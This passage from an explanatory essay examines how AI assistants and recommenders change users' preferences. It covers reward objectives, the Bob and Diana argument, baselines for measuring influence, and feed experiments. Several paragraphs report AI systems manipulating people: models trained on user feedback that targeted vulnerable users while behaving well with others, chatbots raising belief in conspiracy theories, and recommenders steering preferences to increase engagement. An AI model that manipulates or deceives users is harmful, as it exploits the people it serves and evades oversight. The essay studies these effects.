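Each self's ratings rank the available policies and also determine how much that self's gains count against another self's losses. Evidence about what each Bob would choose can establish the rankings but not how to weigh one Bob against the other. Suppose the designer decides to give the two Bobs an equal say by rescaling each one's ratings so that his less preferred action scores 0 and his preferred action scores 1. This doesn't change how either Bob ranks the policies. But over $H$ steps, doing nothing now scores $H$, while showing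 conspiracy theories throughout scores $H - 1$, because the first exposure scores 0. Real-time reward now favours leaving Bob alone at every horizon. By the same arithmetic, it favours continuing to show conspiracy theories to a Bob who starts out convinced.

Convinced Bob may care more, in which case rescaling the original numbers discards a real difference between the two Bobs. To establish this, the designer would need a measure that applies to both, such as how pleasant their lives feel. Such a measure may exist, but an assistant that relied on it would be maximising Bob's pleasure, and its designer would have taken a position on what is good for him.

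The dispute is older than AI. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to assess people's welfare when their tastes change. According to Carroll and colleagues, his method relies on comparing a person's judgements from before and after the change.

They also construct a case in which adding up real-time ratings goes against what every self wants. The AI's intervention puts a person in a second preference state, and doing nothing returns them to the first. The ratings are:

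| | AI does nothing | AI intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 5 | 0 |
| Second state | 25 | 20 |

In both states, the person would rather the AI did nothing. The second row is the first with 20 added to each entry. Over three steps, doing nothing yields 15 in real-time reward. Intervening twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, the highest possible total. But the first self values that policy at only 5, against 15 for inaction, and the second self values it at 65, against 75 for inaction.

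The extra 20 could reflect a real benefit. If the second state is like having recovered from depression, moving the person into it may be a kindness, even if they would never ask for it. Carroll and colleagues consider this possibility and conclude that the AI should respect the person's autonomy, since the person's selves agree. This conclusion is plausible, but it is a value judgement, even though the case has no normative ambiguity.

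The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a more careful sum. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises it, a rational choice follows a weighted aggregate of the values of one's past, present and future selves. With Bob's original ratings and a fixed weight for each Bob, doing nothing is better if unconvinced Bob's weight is more than about 1.8 times convinced Bob's. Otherwise, showing him the material is at least as good. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant advance but ask how anyone would choose the weights in practice. They would also count any such fixed mixture as a privileged reward.

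### Later work

Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and they conclude that robustness alone makes alignment trivial, since doing nothing always satisfies the requirement. They sketch an alternative in which the AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end on everything that happened.

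This limit would not help with Bob, because he would look back with approval whether the AI showed him the material throughout and convinced him, or did nothing and left him unconvinced. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep the person's beliefs well grounded, so the choice between the two policies would have to rest on those requirements. Designers would need to define manipulation and decide how much of it to tolerate.

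*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* gives some support to the worry about lock-in. It simulates a population of people with personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it, while social conditions drift or suddenly shift. When the pull does not adapt, it can hold users to values that no longer suit their circumstances. But the model assumes that one set of values is best for the conditions at any given time, and that users do better the closer they are to it. Bob's case includes no such standard, so the simulation does not help to choose between the Bobs.

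*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports simulations in which language models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate users even when only 2% of users were susceptible. The models identified the vulnerable users and behaved well with everyone else, which makes the manipulation harder to detect. The experiments do not compare the eight objectives.

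*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which moral preferences an AI should follow when they change over time. Its answer depends on why they changed. If someone's later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, the AI should take the change into account, but it might ignore changes that are not legitimate. Developers would then need to know what caused a change before choosing a technical method for handling it, and they would need a view about which causes are legitimate.

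## Two cases with the same mathematics and opposite verdicts

The flaws in these eight objectives don't show that every other objective would fail too. But Carroll and colleagues' strongest argument that designers must make a substantive moral choice also covers objectives nobody has written yet. They compare Bob with Diana, the tired user whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise.

### The trainer and the conspiracy theories

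The two cases match at every point:

| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| State at the start | Unconvinced | Tired |
| What the AI can do | Show conspiracy theories, or nothing | Nudge her to exercise, or nothing |
| State after the AI acts | Convinced | Energised |
| State after the AI does nothing | Unconvinced | Tired |
| Ratings in the starting state | −100 for acting, +10 for nothing | −100 for acting, +10 for nothing |
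| Ratings in the other state | +100 for acting, −100 for nothing | +100 for acting, −100 for nothing |

Many people condemn an AI that turns Bob into a believer but approve of a trainer that gets Diana off the couch. They may think of energised Diana as her "higher self", whose judgement deserves more weight, and they think nothing of the kind about convinced Bob. These reactions lead to an argument with three premises:

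- A general rule for choosing policies responds only to the structure of a problem, meaning its states, actions, transition probabilities and ratings.
- Bob's case and Diana's case have the same structure.
- The right policy is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana.

If all three are true, every general rule goes wrong in at least one of the two cases. Carroll and colleagues argue more cautiously that even if each case has a single correct policy, the structure alone may not be enough to identify it. They assume the two verdicts only for the sake of argument.

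The strong thesis also requires showing that whatever a designer adds to tell the two cases apart includes a judgement that one change of preference is better, or more legitimate, than the other.

### Why a rule that ignores names must treat the cases alike

The conclusion has a short proof. Write $M_B$ for Bob's problem and $M_D$ for Diana's, with the same horizon. Let $f$ be the matching in the table, which pairs unconvinced with tired, convinced with energised, showing conspiracy theories with nudging, and doing nothing with doing nothing. For all preference states θ and θ′ and every action $a$,

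$$T_D(f(\theta') \mid f(\theta), f(a)) = T_B(\theta' \mid \theta, a)$$

$$R^D_{f(\theta)}(f(a)) = R^B_{\theta}(a)$$

The first equation means that matching actions lead to matching states with the same probability, and the second that matching selves give matching actions the same rating. (Both leave out the state of the outside world, since each problem has only one.)

Now let $F$ be any rule that takes a problem and returns the policies it counts as best. The rule ignores names if renaming everything in a problem does no more than rename the policies in the answer:

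$$F(f(M)) = f(F(M))$$

Renaming Bob's problem gives Diana's, so $F(M_D) = f(F(M_B))$. If the rule requires the AI to leave Bob alone, it also requires the AI to leave Diana alone. If it requires the AI to nudge Diana, it also requires the AI to show Bob conspiracy theories. A mixed schedule, such as acting on alternate days, would be the same for both. If acting and doing nothing are equally good under the rule, it fails to exclude the wrong policy in either case.

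As the proof requires, seven of the eight objectives give the same verdict in both cases. Final reward and, given a long enough horizon, real-time reward have the AI act, while the other five have it do nothing. This holds even for the objectives that give inaction a special role, because doing nothing for Bob is mathematically the same as doing nothing for Diana. The exception is privileged reward, which can give the "right" verdict in both cases if the designer chooses unconvinced Bob as the authority in one and energised Diana in the other. To make that choice, the designer has to look at what the states represent.

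Carroll and colleagues claim slightly more than the proof supports. They imagine a single system that starts at random in Bob's case or in Diana's, and conclude that any objective must fail in one of them. But if the system's record shows which case it is in, an objective can use unconvinced Bob's ratings in the first and energised Diana's in the second. They concede elsewhere that such tailored objectives are easy to write for simple examples. They worry about open-ended settings, such as social media. Anything a feed shows may affect a user's hobbies, travel plans or politics, and nobody can list in advance which of these changes the feed should encourage, avoid or ignore.

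### Systems that can read the names

The eight objectives are formulas, and a formula that adds up ratings cannot distinguish encouraging a jog from promoting a conspiracy theory. An assistant built on a language model can, because it processes the words themselves, and its developers can train it to encourage exercise and refuse to promote conspiracy theories. The premise that a general rule responds only to structure is therefore true of the objectives in the comparison but false of many systems that people use.

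This lets a designer escape the proof, but something must still make the AI treat the two cases differently. If developers write a principle against promoting conspiracy theories, or reward answers that avoid doing so, they have already decided that the AI should treat Bob's case differently. If they instead let each user decide, they have to choose which Diana to ask, just as they did with Bob.

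### Whether the verdicts really differ

Few people would object to leaving Bob alone. The verdict on Diana is less certain. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her may be paternalistic, since she might be right to want to be left alone. They label nudging her as hard to assess and doing nothing as roughly acceptable. If those labels are correct, the argument fails as a claim about what an AI should do, because a rule that recommends inaction in both cases does nothing unacceptable in either.

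A weaker conclusion still follows if the trainer may nudge Diana but doesn't have to, while nobody may convert Bob. More policies are then permissible for Diana than for Bob, and a rule that ignores names can't produce both lists. Such a rule therefore can't tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. An AI could still behave acceptably by avoiding both kinds, but it would give up every permissible benefit that has the same structure as a harm.

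A defender could try to restore the original conclusion with a second case in which doing nothing is clearly wrong. Suppose Erin, who has diabetes, has stopped taking insulin because she wrongly believes it is poison. She tells her assistant never to mention the subject. If the assistant explains the evidence, she changes her mind and wants reminders from then on. Her four ratings could match Bob's, and far more people would condemn silence here than in Diana's case.

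But the verdict on Erin is clear because she will become dangerously ill without insulin, and the four numbers don't include that. A model that included her health would no longer match Bob's. This is a general problem for the argument, because when two cases clearly deserve opposite treatment, critics can usually point to a fact that explains why and object that the model should have included it.

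### Whether the description is incomplete

The same complaint applies to the original pair, since Bob's and Diana's cases may look identical only because the model includes so little. The theories Bob sees may be false, while the trainer's advice is sound. Diana may have installed the trainer herself, while Bob may never have asked for the material. A fuller model would include deception, consent and truth, and the two cases would then have different mathematical structures.

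Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but reply that designers will find it very hard in practice to include everything relevant, especially if they have to collect it from people as ratings. A system could plausibly learn the same or nearly the same ratings in two cases that call for opposite treatment. They add that this could happen even if the system knew each self's true ratings, unless something put the ratings of different selves and different people on a common scale.

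This reply doesn't depend on the two cases matching exactly. If tired Diana rated a nudge at −95 instead of −100, a rule could use that difference to tell the cases apart. But those five points have nothing to do with why people judge the cases differently, and the gap could easily be reversed for the next user.

The reply is convincing about ratings, but designers can record other things. A system can keep the full text of what it told Bob, check the claims against reliable sources, and log whether Diana switched the trainer on. These records will contain gaps and errors, but that doesn't show that a good enough description is impossible.

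A better reply is that recording a feature does not determine how to use it. Suppose the model gains an entry $d$, which is 1 if the AI has told the person something false and 0 otherwise. It is 1 in Bob's case and 0 in Diana's, so a rule can now separate them. The rule "serve the changed self only if $d = 0$" protects Bob and gets Diana moving, while "serve the changed self only if $d = 1$" does the reverse. Both rules use the same facts, so someone still has to choose the first over the second.

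Choosing which features to record is therefore less of a moral choice than it seems. Whether a statement was false is a question of fact, and so is whether Diana installed the trainer. Designers who worry that their own values will affect the selection can record as many features as possible, including the time of day and the size of the text. They make the moral choice when they decide which of these features affect what the AI may do. Suppose the trainer exaggerated the benefits of a short walk. Someone who cares most about honesty and someone who cares most about health can agree on what it told Diana and still disagree about whether the exaggeration makes the nudge wrong.

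Truth may be easier to agree on in Bob's case, because both Bobs may already care about it. Convinced Bob does not want to believe falsehoods. He thinks the theory is true. If both selves want the AI to follow whichever of them is better informed, their dispute turns on a fact, and evidence about the theory could settle it without anyone ranking their preferences. (This assumes that they also agree on what counts as evidence, which believers in conspiracy theories and their critics often do not.)

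A fuller description doesn't resolve Diana's case, because tired Diana and energised Diana may agree about every benefit of exercise and still want different things. A designer who approves of the nudge needs another justification, such as an arrangement Diana made with the trainer beforehand, and then has to explain why that arrangement should bind her now. So a fuller description might spare the designer a substantive moral choice in the other case, but not in Diana's.

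### Experiments that changed beliefs in both directions

Researchers have come close to testing a matched pair with real people, although both halves concern conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and the researchers analysed only those who started at 50 or above. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, lasting about eight minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned the model either to argue against the theory or to discuss something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

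In the first main experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. About 27% of those who discussed the theory in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with about 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation.

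These figures predate a correction to the study's data. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had left stray rows in the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the researchers still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar effect for antisemitic conspiracy theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce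 Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

The opposite half of the pair comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, the 2026 study in which a chatbot argued for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. It consists of four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total. With GPT-4o, either in its standard form or without safeguards, the researchers found no detectable difference between the size of the rise when the chatbot argued for the theory and the size of the fall when it argued against. The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models. Three of these moved belief substantially in both directions:

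| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, lowered belief by 14 points even when told to raise it, mostly because it argued against the theory instead. The corrective conversations came right after, so nobody knows how long the raised beliefs would have lasted.

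The two halves resemble Bob's case and its mirror image, in which an AI talks a believer out of a theory. They partly support the premise that influences people judge differently can share a structure. The experiments measured how much beliefs changed, which corresponds to the transition function. They did not measure how each self would rate the conversation at every step, so the four numbers in the table about Bob and Diana have no counterpart in the data. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a change of belief alone should count as a change in someone's reward function, although their model allows this.

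The effects were also less symmetric when the researchers measured more than belief. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After conversations against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. After conversations meant to promote the theory, it rose by no more than about 9 points with any of the models. A description that included what people would share publicly would therefore distinguish the two directions better than one that included only their beliefs.

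Two influences in the same direction provide a closer match. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two further experiments with 2,193 participants to find out why the original conversations lowered belief. In one version they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief fell about as much as it did without the warning. A model that records only beliefs and how they change would treat the two versions as the same, but someone who thinks people are entitled to know when an AI is trying to persuade them will judge the versions differently. The model could easily record whether participants were warned, though the similar results cannot settle whether leaving out the warning wronged anyone.

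*Just the Facts* also found that the only change to the conversations that substantially weakened the effect was having the AI argue without factual evidence and reasoning. This suggests that participants were responding to evidence. That evidence was nearly all accurate in the 2024 study, where a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true and the other as misleading. In the 2026 study, by contrast, about 23% of standard GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were clearly false, compared with under 5% of its claims against them. Truth is therefore a plausible candidate for what the four numbers leave out.

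Accuracy does not completely separate the two directions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by about 4.6 points, while conversations against still lowered it by about 11. The increase was this small partly because the model argued against the theory in some conversations where it was assigned to promote it. But even with the standard model, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points on average. An AI can lead someone to a false conclusion with statements that are individually true. A designer who records only whether each statement is false would miss such cases. To catch them, the designer must decide when a selection of true statements becomes misleading enough to forbid.

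## The baseline: what a person would have wanted without the AI

Designers who do not want to judge when a selection of true statements is misleading could instead compare how each person develops with the AI to how they would have developed without it. Natural-shifts reward, the constrained objective and the formal definition of influence all depend on such a comparison. It raises the factual question of what would have happened without the AI, and the question of authority, of why that course of events should limit what the AI may do. Even a perfect answer to the factual question would not answer the question of authority.

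### Six meanings of "without the AI"

Much of the work on baselines concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that a user sees. Carroll and colleagues list four comparisons that researchers have used there: a feed in time order, another recommender, no platform at all, and random recommendations. With the inaction policy and an idealised user, that makes six candidates:

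- No action: the person can open the system, but it does nothing. Causal methods for removing an incentive to influence need a default action of this kind too.
- No product: nobody built the system, so the person spends the time on something else.
- A random recommender: the system picks items from its catalogue by chance.
- A feed in time order: the person sees posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.
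- The previous system: the person keeps using whatever came before the version under test.
- A fully informed user: the person develops as they would if they knew everything on offer and could choose freely.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Farah uses a video app for a year. Suppose researchers could measure how much she wants expensive clothes, from 0 to 100, and rerun her year under each baseline. With the app as it is, she ends the year at 62.

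| Comparison | Farah's score after a year | Apparent effect of the app |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 45 | +17 |
| No product | 70 | −8 |
| Random videos | 50 | +12 |
| Time order | 61 | +1 |
| Last year's version | 66 | −4 |
| Fully informed Farah | 30 | +32 |

If the developers count a gap of 5 points or less as harmless, the app is harmless compared with the time-ordered feed and with last year's version. It has made Farah keener on expensive clothes than random videos would have, but less keen than she would have been with no product, because she would have spent her evenings watching television full of fashion advertisements. The time-ordered feed gives nearly the same result as the app because it shows her the fashion accounts she follows, most of which the app suggested to her. People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about whether the app influenced her, and in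 which direction.

In practice, too, a developer who wants to know what an app does to people can get different answers depending on whether the baseline is the app without personalisation or no app at all. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which researchers paid some participants to turn off personalised recommendations for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Those who turned off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who stopped using the app showed no significant change in later use, but their mental health was worse.

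Using the previous system as the baseline also has a weakness, because small increases can add up. Suppose each new version of Farah's app raises her score by 4 points more than the version before it did. Every version passes the 5-point test, but after ten versions the total is 40 points.

The candidate baselines also fit a chat assistant less well than a feed. A conversation has no equivalent of a chronological feed, and a random reply would be gibberish. The assistant could stay silent, but silence can also convey information. If Erin, who wrongly believes that insulin is poison, asks her assistant whether she is right and gets no answer, she may conclude that the matter is in doubt. Carroll and colleagues say that designers have more reason to be cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

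### A random recommender as "natural" change

The most detailed attempt to build a baseline into a recommender comes from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to separate the preference changes a recommender causes from those that happen "naturally". They first defined natural changes as those an "omniscient" user would undergo, meaning someone with direct access to all content, the ability to process it, and full control over how their own preferences develop. No such user exists to supply data, so they substituted a recommender that picks items at random, reasoning that it at least isn't designed to steer users.

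A random feed is a poor approximation to what a fully informed user would choose. If 80% of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, a random feed is about 80% gossip, while a fully informed user could ignore all of it. People often defer to what they would want if they knew more, so the informed user's preferences have some claim to authority. Since nobody can observe such a user, researchers can only observe the effects of a random feed, and it is hard to see why anyone should defer to those effects.

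To measure how far a recommender takes people from a trusted path, Carroll and colleagues represent both items and preferences as lists of numbers. The value of an item $x$ to someone with preferences $u$ is the product $x^\top u$, which is large when the two match. If $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ their actual preferences and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences they would have had on the trusted path, the distance is

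$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The distance is large when people enjoy things that their counterparts on the trusted path would not. It can be zero even if preferences have changed. If the app gives Farah a love of jazz, and she would have enjoyed the same recordings just as much on the trusted path, the change adds nothing to the distance. The constrained objective would still forbid it.

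Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, because researchers can't directly observe a real person's preferences to check the method. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and all the users started near 130 degrees. At each step, users moved towards preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy, given what the recommender had been showing them, but kept some of their existing tastes. Users were also designed to be more predictable in certain parts of the circle. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users there, which created an incentive to manipulate them.

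They then trained recommenders to maximise engagement either at the next step only or over the long run. Some versions also got credit when the user's choices would have pleased the user's initial self, and the self that a random recommender would have produced, with equal weight on all three ratings. These are the average scores over 1,000 simulated runs (the totals reflect rounding):

| Choices rated by | Next step only | Long run | Long run, with extra credit |
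|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-run recommender got the most engagement by driving users away from their starting preferences and bunching them in one region. With the extra credit, users stayed much closer to both trusted paths. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%. The high total in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because that recommender was trained on the same three ratings that make up the total. The experiment is good evidence that a recommender can learn to stay near a chosen path, but it could not have shown that Carroll and colleagues chose the right one.

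The random recommender also changed its users' preferences. They stayed fairly varied but drifted in the opposite direction from the changes caused by the engagement-driven systems. So a designer needs some reason to trust the "natural" change in this simulation, as with any other change.

In practice, developers would have to estimate both paths from records of what people clicked. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on such records from simulated users, and it ranked the long-run recommenders with and without extra credit in the correct order. Its individual estimates were less reliable. For one long-run recommender without extra credit, the model estimated that the "natural" selves would rate users' choices at +1.48, but the true figure was −1.83. A developer relying on that estimate would have believed that people on the trusted path would mildly approve of choices they would have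 disliked.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways, and that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. They also warn that no list of safe changes is complete, so the method will penalise some harmless changes. For example, if a good series of videos gets Farah interested in chemistry, and a random feed would almost never have shown it to her, the app loses credit for having taught her something. Staying close only to initial preferences would encourage lock-in, which they also want to avoid.

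### The dispute over algorithmic amplification

Researchers face the factual question when they study whether social media platforms amplify some kinds of content. Amplification means giving content more reach than it would otherwise have had, so measuring it requires a view about what would otherwise have happened. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, 2021) compared Twitter's personalised ranking with a time-ordered feed, to which the company had randomly assigned nearly two million daily active accounts. Ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

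Even people who agree on the time-ordered feed as the baseline can measure departures from it differently. Huszár and colleagues divide reach under ranking by reach under time order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) defines an account's amplification as the number of its posts in users' ranked feeds minus the number in their time-ordered feeds. Suppose ranking takes one account from 1 post to 4, and another from 20 to 30. The first is more amplified by ratio (4 against 1.5), and the second by difference (10 against 3).

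The more serious objection is that the time-ordered feed also reflects the platform's influence. Lum and Lazovich, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), consider the Twitter study the best measurement of its kind to date, but point out that a time-ordered feed shows people the accounts they follow. The platform's account suggestions, search results and earlier rankings all affected whom they chose to follow. Using the time-ordered feed as the baseline therefore leaves this past influence out of the measured effect.

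Lum and Lazovich illustrate this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. The platform shows users the most relevant posts but gives a favoured group of accounts an unfair boost, and users follow some of the accounts they see. After 50 rounds, they compare the favoured accounts' exposure under ranking with their exposure when posts appear in time order. If the boost has been constant throughout, they find no amplification, however large the boost, because the network of followers has absorbed the same bias. If the platform had been fair until then, they would have found that a large boost quadrupled exposure. When the platform reduces a boost without removing it, the favoured accounts can even appear disadvantaged. Unlike real people, these simulated users follow accounts at random, but the same difficulty arises wherever past recommendations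 affect whom people follow.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, conclude that no baseline is universally correct or neutral. They recommend that researchers name their baseline, preferably compare several, and state how long they expect the result to hold, since users in some experiments have taken three to six months to adapt to a change. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court?* adds that the Twitter ratio does not generalise to other platforms. For example, a service that mostly recommends videos from accounts its users do not follow has no obvious time-ordered version.

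This advice works better for reach than for preferences. Stray and colleagues define amplification as the difference between two algorithms while user behaviour stays constant. That makes sense for isolating how much the algorithm contributes to the number of views. But we cannot hold Farah's behaviour constant to find out whether an app changed what she wants, because a change in her behaviour is much of the evidence.

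Lum and Lazovich suggest doing without a baseline for some purposes. If the concern is harmful content, researchers can count how many people see it. That avoids the factual question, but someone then has to decide what content is harmful, the kind of judgement a baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Switching the feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning a feed algorithm on as well as off, whereas most experiments test only turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its ranked or time-ordered feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the time-ordered one, so the assignment turned ranking on for some people, turned it off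 for some, and left others with the feed they already had.

If the two directions had equal and opposite effects, each figure on the right of this table would be the one on the left with its sign reversed. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in the sample differ from one another.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
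| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching ranking on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. None of the figures in the right-hand column is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because the comparison for switching off included about three times as many people as the one for switching on.

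Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and political activists. People new to it began to follow conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they had found. People who had switched to ranking had a 60% higher share of posts from conservative accounts in their time-ordered feeds than people who had not. This result comes from a small part of the sample, but it matches what Lum and Lazovich's simulation would lead one to expect, because the ranked feed had changed the time-ordered feed that serves as its baseline.

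Another explanation is that the two groups differed from the start, because users had chosen their original feeds. People who had made the effort to select time order, for instance, may want more control over what they read and react differently when they lose it. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they cannot rule out differences they did not measure.

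A baseline needs a starting date as well as a policy. The formal definition of influence compares two policies from the same initial state, and someone who has never seen a ranked feed starts in a different state from someone who has used one for years. A developer who turns a system off for existing users and sees no change might conclude that it never influenced them, even if its earlier effects have persisted. Such lasting effects might also explain why a large 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram detected no change in political attitudes when it replaced the ranked feed with a time-ordered one.

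A person's time-ordered feed also depends on what everyone else sees. It still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared (*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, 2025). Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people also learn from ranking what kinds of posts spread, which gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. If ranking were turned off for Farah, she would still see posts that people had written to rank well.

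Researchers need a model to estimate what would happen if everyone switched. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted one to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When they moved all the simulated users to a chronological feed, the users spread their attention over more sources and audiences became less segregated in every simulated month. An experiment that tracks individuals' attitudes could miss such effects. But the model takes what politicians and outlets post as given, so it leaves out the change in supply that Clementson describes. For a system that many people use, "this person without the AI" and "a world without the AI" are therefore different baselines, and the second is much harder to estimate.

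Some researchers state a goal instead of relying on a neutral feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a field experiment with five ways of re-ranking Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers designed four to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, and they registered ten main outcomes in advance, including empathy between groups and mental health. They can compare systems on those outcomes without claiming that any feed is neutral, but they had to decide that less polarisation would be an improvement.

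### Why the unassisted path should count

Suppose researchers could settle the factual question and found that, without the app, television advertising would have raised Farah's desire for expensive clothes to 70. If the developers used this as the baseline for the constrained objective, the app would have to bring her desire to 70 too. An objective meant to keep the app from influencing her would then require it to have the same effect as the advertising. The developers therefore need a further reason to base the app's behavior on what she would have wanted without it.

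Asking people what they prefer does not establish a baseline, because the AI may already have influenced their answers. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer time-ordered feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users of social media prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Heavy use may create a taste for algorithmic feeds, or people with that taste may become heavy users. Unless someone knows which, a baseline drawn from heavy users' answers could include a preference that the algorithm created.

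Philosophers and lawyers have argued about similar baselines for decades. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by whether a proposal makes someone worse or better off than in the expected course of events. "Expected" can refer to what normally happens or to what morality requires. In one of his examples, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and Nozick regards it as a threat.

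In his other example, a drug addict's usual supplier refuses to sell at the normal price and will hand over the drugs only if the addict beats someone up. Morality doesn't require the supplier to sell drugs, but Nozick considers this a threat too, because it leaves the addict worse off than usual. He suggests that when the normal and moral courses differ, the relevant one may be whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral course, which involves no beatings, and the addict prefers the normal one, which is buying drugs at the usual price.

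In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer favours a moral baseline in every case, so a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be. A passer-by who demands a drowning man's savings before rescuing him is making a threat if he has a duty to rescue the man, and a mean offer if he does not.

These views give different results for Hassan, who is addicted to online betting and would bet every evening without his assistant's help. The assistant could suggest other things to do in the evening, or stay silent. If the baseline is what would normally happen, the suggestions count as influence and silence does not. On a view like Wertheimer's, Hassan might have a right not to have companies exploit his addiction, and the relevant baseline would be a life in which they did not. Silence would then leave him short of the baseline, and suggestions would bring him closer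 to it. Nozick's idea of using whichever course the recipient prefers does not settle the matter, because Hassan wants to stop when he wakes up and wants to bet by evening. Silence is not coercion, and neither philosopher was writing about changes of preference, but the same distinction applies here. A baseline can describe what usually happens or what ought to happen, and an argument for using one does not justify using the other.

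Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern face a similar problem in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Roughly, they count an action as harmful if it causes an outcome worse for the person than some default, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. The default explains why deciding not to give a friend a present does not normally harm the friend, even though the friend would have been better off with it.

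Suppose Farah's well-being with the app is 50, and a version without shopping videos would have brought it to 65. Under this definition, the app has not harmed her if the default is 45, the level she would have reached with television advertising, but it has if the default is 60, the level she would have reached had nobody advertised to her. The causal facts are the same in both cases. The definition usefully makes the default an explicit input, so anyone who applies it can see that they have to supply one. But it also assumes a single measure of how well things go for the person, which is what the two Bobs dispute.

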